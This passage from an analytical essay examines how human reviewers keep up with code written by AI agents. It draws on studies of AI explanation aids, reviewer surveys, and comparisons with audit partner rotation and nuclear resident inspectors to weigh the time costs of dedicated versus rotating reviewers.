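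The people best able to review may also become scarcer. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code still did most of the reviews. He et al. cite a study in which AI's additional output concentrated maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. Relying on these reviewers keeps C low in the short run, but it leaves them less time for the work that made them familiar with the code and gives others fewer chances to learn it. All 24 interviewees at Murphy-Hill's company had reviewed code before AI, as had all but 8% of the survey respondents, so we know very little about whether people who start their careers with agents will build the same knowledge.

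### Can a team do without knowing its code?

Some developers think none of this matters much. They argue that if a team states precisely what its software must do and tests it thoroughly, it can judge the software by its behaviour and leave the code to agents. Programmers already trust compilers without reading the instructions they produce. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention the company StrongDM, which tells its agents "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and a 2026 paper by Monperrus that declares the end of code review. By contrast, the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which produces a version of Linux, require human review of every change.

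The figures from He and colleagues give the optimists some support. Although people reviewed a smaller share of the code, developers did not later reverse a larger proportion of changes. Developers were also not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. The paper also cites a controlled experiment in which code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to build on. If unfamiliarity were already causing serious damage, we might expect some sign of it in these results.

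However, these measures would miss many of the problems that cognitive debt should cause. They don't cover outages or undiscovered faults. Agents had also written most of the company's code for less than a year, and Storey's student team did well for seven weeks too. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

Tests also can't check a requirement that nobody thought to write down. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, sometimes because the change broke other code. In the online shop with the nightly accounting program, a test could confirm that invoices print the day before the month, but somebody has to know that the accounting program reads the invoices before they can ask for that test. A team that works from specifications still needs context about purposes and dependencies, even if it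 needs to know much less about how the code works. Unlike a compiler, which translates by fixed rules, an agent has to fill in whatever the specification leaves open.

Storey agrees in principle with a related objection, that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good documentation should prevent cognitive debt in any well-run team. But Storey argues that AI makes it so easy to add code that even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately to keep up. One of Storey's suggestions is that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before release. For a firm like the one He and colleagues studied, that would mean finding reviewers for nearly a third of its pull requests and asking many other reviewers to read more closely.

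Whether it is worth keeping up with code that agents write depends on how often a person will have to step in. Suppose keeping up takes ten minutes per change, and an engineer who hasn't kept up needs two working days (960 minutes) to learn enough to fix a serious problem that the agents can't. If one change in 100 leads to such a problem, skipping the reading loses an average of 9.6 minutes per change, about as much time as keeping up takes. If it is one in 1,000, keeping up takes about ten times as much time as it saves. Better agents therefore strengthen the case for leaving the code unread, at least for software that can safely be out of order for two days. For a hospital's or a bank's systems, the delay could do far more harm than the loss of the engineer's time. The two days are also likely to become longer as unread changes accumulate, and after a few years there may be nobody left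 who knows what the original design was for.

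## Can AI explanations give reviewers the context more cheaply?

A reviewer who hasn't kept up with a project can now ask an AI model to explain it. This could reduce C, the time spent acquiring context, because reading an answer is usually quicker than searching for one. The saving depends on whether the answer exists somewhere the model can find it and how long the reviewer takes to check it.

### What the aids can and can't recover

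Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a tool Meta built to help people review agents' code. They distinguish what a change does from why someone made it. For example, a summary might say that a change adds a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service, while the purpose is to stop the application from hanging when that service doesn't respond.

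Suppose the reviewer is new to the project and an agent makes this change in the online shop, where the outside service processes card payments. A summary describes what changed, which the reviewer could also learn from the diff. A guided walkthrough adds a sensible order for reading the files. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), reviewers complained that alphabetical file lists separate code from its tests and mix trivial files with important ones. Many rearranged the files in their heads, and one reported keeping the next three to six files in mind.

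Question-answering tools search the rest of the codebase and its history. Other tools look for recorded reasons for design decisions. ARCTIC, for example, reads the developer's conversation with the agent, the agent's plans and any linked tasks. Many teams also write guides to project conventions for their agents, and human reviewers can read these too.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Where the answer is | Aid that can supply it |
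|---|---|---|
| What does the code do differently? | The diff | Summary |
| How do the changed files work together? | The changed files | Walkthrough |
| Which pages of the shop use the payment call? | The rest of the codebase | Question answering |
| Why does the call need a timeout? | The developer's conversation with the agent | Recorded design reasons |
| How should payment code report a failure? | The team's written conventions | Project guide |
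| Is five seconds long enough? | A senior developer's memory | None |

On the last night of each month, the payment company can take eight seconds to respond. The senior developer learned this in a phone call and never wrote it down, but would immediately reject the proposed five-second timeout because of it. The project's history shows only that somebody added a three-second timeout two years ago and removed it a month later without noting the reason. A model that searched the history could report the removal and suggest asking about it, but it couldn't supply the reason, and it might just describe five seconds as a sensible limit.

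Maddila and colleagues tested how well ARCTIC recovers the purposes of 121 agent-written changes. About 88% of the purposes it proposed matched a researcher's list, and it found about 88% of the purposes on that list. It took 52 seconds per change, probably much less than a newcomer would need to read the same material. But the researcher made the list using the same kinds of conversations and documents that ARCTIC uses, so the test covered only purposes that had left some written trace.

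### Reviewers say that AI helps

In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey at one company, 79% of the 996 respondents who described how they used AI in review used it to understand changes or guide their reading. Some interviewees asked for summaries or line-by-line walkthroughs, and others asked pointed questions about possible problems. They turned to AI more often when the code was unfamiliar or the change was large or complex, which is when C should be highest.

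In the survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Similarly, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, while 11% said slower. Yet none of the survey's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up with reviews, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't.

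This could be because busier reviewers are more likely to use AI, rather than because AI makes it harder to keep up. One interviewee built a review agent because reviews were arriving fast enough to fill an eight-hour day. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and AI lowers it by two points for anyone who uses it. If busy reviewers start at 8 and use AI, they report 6, while less busy reviewers who don't use it report 4. The AI users report more difficulty even though AI has helped all of them.

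The same correlation could appear if AI didn't help and busy people were simply more willing to try it. Or AI might make each review faster, but authors respond by submitting more changes. We can't tell these explanations apart from a single survey. Since 82% of respondents had used AI for review, those who hadn't were a small and perhaps unusual group. A firm could get a clearer answer by giving the AI aids to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers.

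In the survey, 32% of respondents also said that AI review feedback went wrong at least half the time because the model lacked implicit project knowledge, and 28% said the same about missing code or documents from outside the pull request. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of AI comments. Better search could supply the missing code and documents, but somebody has to write down the implicit knowledge before search can find it.

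About half of respondents (48%) had tried documenting such knowledge for AI review. If a maintainer spends two hours on a guide that saves each outside reviewer five minutes, the time saved will match the time spent after 24 reviews, as long as the guide stays accurate. But one interviewee said that agents sometimes followed documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended, which created more friction.

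Two studies at Swedish companies add further opinions but don't measure the saving. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson tried two versions of an assistant at WirelessCar, a software company. One produced a review in advance and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the review in advance, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The researchers call their design semi-controlled and studied perceptions and preferences, so the experiment can't show whether either version reduced C. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said that an AI review tool saved them time. Four said that its reviews sometimes just explained the code, which is presumably of little use to people who already know it.

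### Experiments on understanding and reviewing

Controlled experiments have produced less favourable results than the survey, but most of them used code that required almost no project knowledge. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six pieces of Java, each about 30 to 70 lines long. They could ask Google's Gemini for help with three of the pieces. They then answered four questions about each piece without AI.

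The students scored 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it. Since most scores were already high, AI had little room to improve them. The researchers also set minimum and maximum reading times, so the experiment didn't test whether AI saves time.

The researchers measured mental effort by attaching a small motor to each student's shoulder or arm. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. People react more slowly when another task demands more of their attention. Reactions were 11% slower when students had AI, but the students didn't rate those tasks as significantly more demanding. They had to read both the code and the explanation and decide whether the two agreed. About a quarter read the explanations instead of the code, and one of them reported having "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

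People who don't notice this extra effort may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. That is a reason to be cautious about the 68% who reported faster reviews, although professionals who use AI every day may judge the time saved better than students do.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested explanations during review itself. They asked 34 people, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine small changes to Python programs. An AI model recommended a decision each time, with different amounts of explanation:

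| What the reviewer saw | Agreed with the AI | Average time per change | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 164 seconds | 3.4 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 148 seconds | 3.8 |
| The same, plus explanations linked to particular lines | 77% | 166 seconds | 4.0 |

The differences in time were small enough to be due to chance. The AI's recommendation always matched the project's original decision, so agreeing with it counted as the right answer. Adding reasons therefore made people more accurate by this standard without measurably slowing them down. Because of an assignment error, some changes appeared with one type of explanation more often than with others, which may account for part of the difference.

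The more serious problem is that all the AI's recommendations were correct. If people followed bad recommendations as readily as correct ones, they would reject 33% of the bad ones when the AI gave no reasons and 11% when it did. Gao and colleagues propose a further experiment with a mix of correct and flawed recommendations. They also chose changes that people could understand without knowing the project, so C was close to zero however much the AI explained.

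*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), the 15-person experiment on an existing codebase, involved more context. Ten participants said the AI assistant had not helped them understand the code. But they were adding features, and several used the assistant to write code rather than explain it. One said it let them avoid thinking about the other parts of the codebase that their code interacted with. In Beko's onboarding experiment, which did use a real system, the AI-only tours led to the lower quiz scores.

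Records from real projects can show whether review gets faster, but not whether explanations are the cause. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions got quicker responses, though those pull requests may also have been easier to review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. Reviews in which AI agents took part often reached decisions faster but were no better in quality. A fast decision may mean that the reviewer understood the change quickly or gave up on understanding it.

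### An explanation can repeat the agent's mistake

The main objection to relying on AI explanations is that they may repeat the mistake behind the code. If the code rests on the false assumption that the payment company always responds within five seconds, the agent's explanation will probably describe the timeout as generous, and so match the code even though both are wrong.

Using a different model may not help. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, the Claude model found them all every time. When recognising the bug required specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure that knowledge was. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values.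 In all five attempts, the model raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

The third experiment used four models from three families, and detection still ranged from 0% to 100%. A second model can catch a mistake that only the first one makes, but not one that depends on a fact neither model has, such as the payment company being slow at month end.

ARCTIC includes a partly independent check. One model describes the code without seeing the agent's account of it, and another compares that description with the developer's purpose. The comparison can reveal whether the agent left something out or added something the developer didn't ask for. It wouldn't reveal the timeout problem, because the agent did what the developer wanted.

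The tool also picks out the parts of a change that most need human scrutiny. In a test on 208 changes with known problems, its top five suggestions included a real defect for about 10% of the changes, compared with 3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. The researchers had excluded problems that nobody could detect from the diff alone, which require the most context. A reviewer who read only the highlighted parts would therefore miss many defects.

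Even a low error rate matters when people read many explanations. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports that explanations by an assistant called CodeAid were accurate 95% of the time. If errors are independent, someone who reads ten explanations has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Newer models may be more accurate, but the reviewer still doesn't know which explanations are wrong.

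### Claims that a reviewer can test

Checking an explanation can take less time than finding the information unaided if each claim links to a line of code, a test or a log that the reviewer can inspect. Suppose an outsider would need 30 minutes to acquire the context alone, and an explanation with eight claims takes three minutes to read. If the links let the reviewer check each claim in 30 seconds, the total is seven minutes, but if the reviewer has to search for evidence for three minutes per claim, the total is 27 minutes, only three fewer than working alone.

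Some evidence suggests that the form of an explanation matters. The literature review on AI assistants describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code. Programmers using it answered 90% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65% for those using a chatbot in the code editor. The experiment compared two AI aids, so it doesn't show how either compares with no AI.

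Explanations linked to lines may also make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the AI. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, everyone who questioned the AI's reasoning in their written comments had seen the linked explanations. One person noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation and overruled the recommendation. Overruling the AI was always a mistake in this experiment, but the same willingness to disagree would be valuable with a less reliable model.

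Reviewers should probably spend most of their checking time on claims that something doesn't exist or can't happen, because these are much harder to test than others. A reviewer can confirm "The checkout page calls this function" with one click, but an explanation can't link to a single line that proves "Nothing else depends on this format." A search would miss a hidden dependency such as the shop's nightly accounting program.

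Evidence can sometimes replace knowledge that nobody wrote down. If the shop logs how long each payment takes, an explanation could link to last year's figures, and the reviewer would see the eight-second responses without hearing about the phone call. An agent's own tests are weaker evidence, because the agent could easily write a passing test in which a simulated payment company responds in one second.

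### What reviewers say they need before they trust a change

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Respondents chose the kind of evidence that most often convinces them they have checked a change enough to approve it:

| Most common reason to approve | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
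|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation is convincing | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Few people treat an explanation as enough evidence to approve an AI-authored change, whether it comes from the description or the person who prompted the agent. The fall from 15.9% to 8.8% could be chance, but the shift from tests to the reviewer's own reasoning is clear. Some respondents complained of superficial AI-generated tests and of explanations that made them less certain.

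These answers are self-reported, and busy reviewers may be less careful in practice. If reviewers do insist on reasoning through the critical cases themselves, AI can reduce C by helping them find those cases, but much of V, the time spent checking, remains. AI may even increase V, because 61% of respondents said they require more evidence for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones.

Reviewers also want to know who is responsible for a change. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29% of respondents when AI had written the change, compared with 15% when a person had. In Murphy-Hill's survey, 26% of those who rated ways to ease the review burden put more information about the author's intent and decisions among the two most helpful. One engineering manager asks the team to submit a plan with each change to explain the design and the reasons for it. *Who Pays the Review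 Cost?* lists records of such reasons and logs of how people tested the code among the kinds of evidence researchers still need to evaluate.

A written plan for the shop's timeout would at least show that the developer chose five seconds without consulting anyone. An assistant could then use the project's history to suggest who to ask, such as the person who removed the earlier timeout.

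## Should the same reviewer stay with a project, or should reviewers rotate?

Written plans and records help every new reviewer, but a team can also save time by changing reviewers less often. A dedicated reviewer, who reviews the same project repeatedly, has to learn it only once, while rotation requires each new reviewer to learn it. The time saved is easy to calculate, but it is harder to tell whether a dedicated reviewer becomes less critical over the years, or what happens when they leave.

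### Spreading the learning over many reviews

So far, C has meant the context a reviewer acquires for one review. Here, let C be the hours it takes to learn a whole project, V the hours it takes to check each change, and k the number of reviews a person does before somebody else takes over. The average time per review is

V + C/k

As an illustration, suppose C is 40 hours, the rough estimate for a newcomer at Beko, and V is two hours:

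| Reviews before replacement (k) | Learning time per review | Average time per review | Share spent on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 h | 42 h | 95% |
| 5 | 8 h | 10 h | 80% |
| 20 | 2 h | 4 h | 50% |
| 50 | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 29% |

Most of the saving comes in the first few reviews. Keeping a reviewer for five reviews instead of one saves 32 hours per review, while going from 20 to 50 saves just over one hour. Context takes up more than half of the time only while k is below C/V, which is 20 here, so whether reviewers spend most of their time on context depends partly on how long a firm keeps them on the project.

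The first row is unrealistic, because nobody would spend a week learning a project for a single two-hour review. METR's contractors took about 80 minutes longer than its maintainers to fix an issue, so an outsider can perhaps learn enough for one change in that time. Thirty changes at 80 minutes each take the same 40 hours. If a firm expects somebody to do fewer than 30 reviews, it saves time by letting them learn only what each change requires. The reviews may be worse, though, since METR's contractors often disagreed about which solutions were acceptable.

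The formula also assumes that the project stays the same between reviews. Suppose other people review n changes between one of this person's reviews and the next, and keeping up with each takes u hours. The average becomes

V + C/k + nu

If n is 12 and u is ten minutes, keeping up adds two hours to every review. The reviewer who stays for 50 reviews then needs 4.8 hours for each instead of 2.8, and staying longer doesn't reduce the added two hours.

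If agents produce enough changes, even a dedicated reviewer falls behind. Suppose the reviewer has 20 hours a week, fully reviews five changes at two hours each, and spends ten minutes reading each of the others. The remaining ten hours are enough for 60 more changes, so the reviewer can follow 65 a week. If agents make 95, 30 remain unread. After eight weeks, the reviewer would need 40 hours to read the 240 unread changes, as long as it took to learn the project.

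At that point, the reviewer might as well study the current version as a newcomer would. They still remember why the older parts exist, but have lost most other benefits of staying. Few developers have even 20 hours. Bosu and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent an average of about six hours a week reviewing code and preparing it for review. A developer with six hours who fully reviewed two changes could follow only 14 a week.

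### Does a long-serving reviewer become less critical?

A person who has approved 200 of an agent's changes without trouble may read the next one less carefully. They may also be reluctant to question their own decisions. If the online shop's payments start failing at the end of the month, the reviewer who approved the five-second timeout may be slower to suspect it than a new reviewer would be.

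Research on code review gives only hints about whether reviewers should rotate. Turzo and Bosu advise against pairing the same two people often, because comments were less useful when an author and reviewer had reviewed each other's code more. At Microsoft, comments from other teams were slightly more useful than those from the author's own team. These results may have more to do with relationships between colleagues than with reviewers getting used to a project. A reviewer doesn't have to protect an agent's feelings and can't expect favours from it, but can still come to trust it too much.

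Audit partner rotation is a better test. An audit's lead partner runs the team and signs off on its work. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and its implementing rules, the lead partner on a US public company's audit must leave after five years and stay away for another five. The same limit applies to the partner who reviews the audit before the firm issues its opinion. In the European Union, the main partners must leave after seven years and stay away for three.

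Partner rotation is meant to bring a fresh look at the client while the audit firm keeps its papers and most of the team. European law also requires firms to rotate their senior staff gradually, so that the whole team doesn't leave at once. American audit records show that changing the partner therefore adds far fewer hours than changing the firm.

Gipper and colleagues also used those records to study audit quality. On average, they found no decline over a partner's five years and little sign that the successor's fresh look improved it. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers stop noticing problems within five years. But every partner in the data knew that a successor would soon examine the same accounts, which is a good reason to be careful. The study can't show how partners would behave if they expected to stay for 20 years.

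A software team could keep its regular reviewer and still reproduce some of that incentive by occasionally having a second person repeat a review without seeing the first verdict. The team would also learn how often the regular reviewer misses something.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to balance familiarity against a fresh view since 1978, when it started its resident inspector programme. Resident inspectors work full time at one site, checking the operator's activities and responding to incidents. The NRC wanted them to know more about conditions at each plant and to verify the operator's performance themselves. Congress worried that frequent contact with the operator's staff would make inspectors lose their objectivity, so the NRC limited how long they could stay.

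Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, traces how the limit changed over the first two decades. He also reports that the GAO found in 1983 that an inspector typically took one to two years to get to know a site fully. The table uses this to show how much of the longest permitted tour remains after an inspector has learned the site:

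| Date of the rule | Longest tour | Share left after learning the site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | 33–67% | Fear of lost objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | 60–80% | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | | GAO's warning that forced moves would waste experience |
| 1988 | 5 years | 60–80% | Objectivity, a fresh look, and experienced staff for other offices |
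| Pilot planned from 1998 | 7 years | 71–86% | Saving on relocation costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | 80–90% | Trouble filling posts |

The NRC has mostly lengthened tours for reasons of staffing or money. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), Hanson supported raising the limit from seven years to ten because the seven-year limit made posts hard to fill. The Commission's decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), told staff to assess later how the change affects recruitment and retention, but did not ask them to check whether inspectors who stay for ten years become less objective.

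Earlier limits provide little evidence on that question either. Callan wrote that experience suggested the five-year limit had helped maintain objectivity, but gave no measurements. The NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports a red rating for objectivity through diverse experience, which it attributes to the government shutdown. It also reports a yellow rating for continuity of staffing, because seven resident offices had fallen below 90% of their planned staff. Neither rating shows whether long-serving inspectors miss more problems.

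Callan's staffing figures suggest that early departures threatened familiarity more than the five-year limit did. In November 1997, junior residents had been at their sites for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. If everyone had stayed the full five years and arrivals had been spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5 years, so many were evidently leaving early. In the 1997 fiscal year, 39 inspectors (22%) left the programme, most of them for other jobs at the NRC. By the GAO's estimate, a typical junior resident was still getting to know the plant.

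A firm that worries about replacing its reviewers every five years may have the same problem. If they usually leave after two, the rotation rule hardly matters, and the firm would gain more by making people want to stay. Rotation can also make the job less attractive. Having to move house was one of the things that put inspectors off, although software reviewers can change projects without moving.

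Letting reviewers return to a project can keep more knowledge, but it weakens the limit on how long they stay. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who finished a tour at one plant, spent several years on matters involving its operator, and then became a resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The investigators did not find that the assignment broke NRC policy, but they did find the NRC's guidance inconsistent. One manual set a seven-year limit on a tour, while another, revised in 2024, allowed managers to approve several tours at the same site, including consecutive ones.

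The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the NRC is mainly guarding against inspectors' sympathy for the people they inspect. Limiting how long reviewers stay may do less to curb their trust in a program that is usually right. A reviewer who has learned where one model tends to make mistakes may also look in the wrong places after the firm switches to another, so a change of model could be a better time for a fresh look than the end of a fixed term.

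### What happens when the reviewer leaves?

The stronger case against relying on one reviewer is that people leave and take their knowledge with them. Researchers have simulated this risk using reviewer recommenders, programs that suggest who should review each change, to replace some of the reviewers in a project's history. They then count the "files at risk", which are files that no more than one remaining developer knows. Developers count as knowing a file if they have written or reviewed part of it. The researchers also measure expertise, which is how much of the code under review the chosen reviewers already know.

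Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, found that always choosing the people who had written most of the files increased the risk of losing knowledge by up to 65%. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, tested other ways of choosing. The table combines results from both papers, compared with the reviewers the projects actually used:

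| How the recommender chooses | Expertise | Files at risk | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reviewed the files before | +15% | +60% | Hajari and colleagues |
| People who would learn most | −41% | +72% | Hajari and colleagues |
| People who would learn and are likely to stay | −26% | −29% | Mirsaeedi and Rigby |
| Sofia: experts, unless only one person knows a file | +6% | −28% | Mirsaeedi and Rigby |
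| SofiaWL: the same, but avoiding busy reviewers | +3% | −28% | Hajari and colleagues |

The first row is close to having dedicated reviewers, who know the code better but share that knowledge among fewer people. Sending reviews to whoever would learn most is close to constant rotation. It has the worst result in both columns, probably because the people with the most to learn are often occasional contributors who soon leave. Rotation protects a project only if the people who learn about it remain available.

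Sofia does better by spreading reviews only where knowledge is scarce. In the simulations, it increased the core developers' workload by only 0.09%. Sofia is also available as a GitHub tool, which gives higher priority to developers who are unlikely to leave.

These are replays of human-written projects, so they can't show how well the replacement reviewers would have done the work. They also assume that somebody who reviews a file comes to know it, which is doubtful when reviewers are in a hurry. Having too few people who know a file could be a bigger problem with agents. When a person writes a file and a colleague reviews it, two people know something about it, but a file written by an agent and reviewed by one person is at risk from the start because only the reviewer knows it.

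The same few reviewers also get tired or run out of time. Hajari and colleagues found that about 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews, and their SofiaWL recommender reduced this concentration by 12%. Agents can add work that a count of pull requests doesn't show. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code.

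Suggesting less busy reviewers isn't enough to spread reviews out. In winter 2023, Rigby and Suskin tested a workload-balancing recommender on 28,000 authors at Meta. Authors accepted a less busy reviewer with reasonable expertise, but they often ignored the recommender's first choice. Review time didn't change. Ignoring the first choice was reasonable if that person didn't know the code, since C would have been higher. A firm that wants to share out its reviews therefore has to train more people before it needs them.

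### Combining continuity with new reviewers

Teams can combine long reviewer assignments with rotation and outside review, as the NRC does. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the agency still assumes it will station at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's rules for certain nuclear fuel plants, sets a normal minimum stay of four years and a maximum of ten. Incoming and outgoing inspectors typically overlap for about three months. Residents must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and visiting specialists do the in-depth inspections of subjects such as radiation protection.

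A software team could overlap reviewers' terms, so that a successor reviews changes alongside the outgoing reviewer. It could keep the same reviewer and periodically ask an outsider to review a change as well. Or it could rotate reviews within a small pool of people who all know the project.

The table compares the hours these designs would take for 100 changes, using illustrative numbers like the earlier ones. Each person who joins permanently spends C hours learning the project. In the overlapping design, a second reviewer replaces the first after 50 changes, and both review five of the changes. In the design with a standing reviewer and an outsider, the outsider also reviews every tenth change, spending 80 minutes on context each time. The pool has three members, who spend ten minutes on each change that another member reviews.

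| Design | C = 4, V = 2 | C = 40, V = 2 | C = 240, V = 2 | C = 40, V = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent reviewer | 204 h | 240 h | 440 h | 1,640 h |
| Standing reviewer and outsiders | 237 h | 273 h | 473 h | 1,813 h |
| Overlapping terms | 218 h | 290 h | 690 h | 1,760 h |
| Pool of three | 245 h | 353 h | 953 h | 1,753 h |
| New reviewer every 20 changes | 220 h | 400 h | 1,400 h | 1,800 h |

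For a small tool that takes half a day to learn, rotating reviewers adds so little work that a team can choose whoever is free. If the tool is also unimportant, there is little reason to get a second opinion.

The choice matters most when C is high and each check is short, as in the third column. There C is 240 hours, the rough estimate for learning a large project, and replacing the reviewer every 20 changes takes more than three times as long as keeping one. Adding occasional outsiders takes only 33 hours more than keeping the permanent reviewer alone. The outsiders may notice things the permanent reviewer no longer questions, but 80 minutes won't prepare any of them to take over.

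Depending on one standing reviewer is a serious weakness if the software runs a hospital or a bank. If that reviewer resigned suddenly, a successor would need about six weeks to learn the project and would have nobody to ask. Overlapping terms help only when people announce their departure in time. The NRC's rules for fuel plants treat the three-month handover as guidance because sudden departures often make a long handover impractical. For such systems, a pool of reviewers, even just two, is probably worth the extra hours.

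The ranking can reverse when pieces of agent work are long. When each change takes two days to check, as in the last column, replacing the reviewer every 20 changes adds only 10% to the total time, much as in an audit. Having an outsider repeat every tenth review then takes the most time of any design, because each repeat adds two days. A pool takes less time and leaves three people who know the project. Alternatively, the outsiders could check only the riskiest part of each change.

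Second reviewers are also more useful on some changes than on others. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* (2026) describes simulations in which a recommender added a reviewer when a change contained files that at most one person knew. Adding a reviewer to every such change, or 16.6% of pull requests, reduced the risk of losing knowledge by 82%. A more selective recommender added a reviewer to only 1.9% of pull requests and still reduced the number of files at risk by 42%.

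The pool's schedule also matters, because people forget what they don't use. If three members take turns reviewing for a month each, each is away for two months at a time. With the invented 90-day memory strength used for the forgetting curve earlier, they would retain about 51% of what they knew. If they rotated weekly instead, they would be away for two weeks at a time, retain about 86%, and have fewer changes to catch up on when they returned.

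No published trial has compared dedicated and rotating reviewers on projects where agents write most of the code, so teams have to choose between them using arithmetic and evidence from other kinds of review. The arithmetic depends most on C and on how quickly the project changes, both of which a firm could measure by asking reviewers to log the time they spend on code outside the change. If no single reviewer can keep up, a team can divide the project into modules and give each reviewer one or two of them. This reduces how much each person has to learn and how many changes they have to follow. It works best when the modules are well separated, and somebody still has to know about the dependencies between them.
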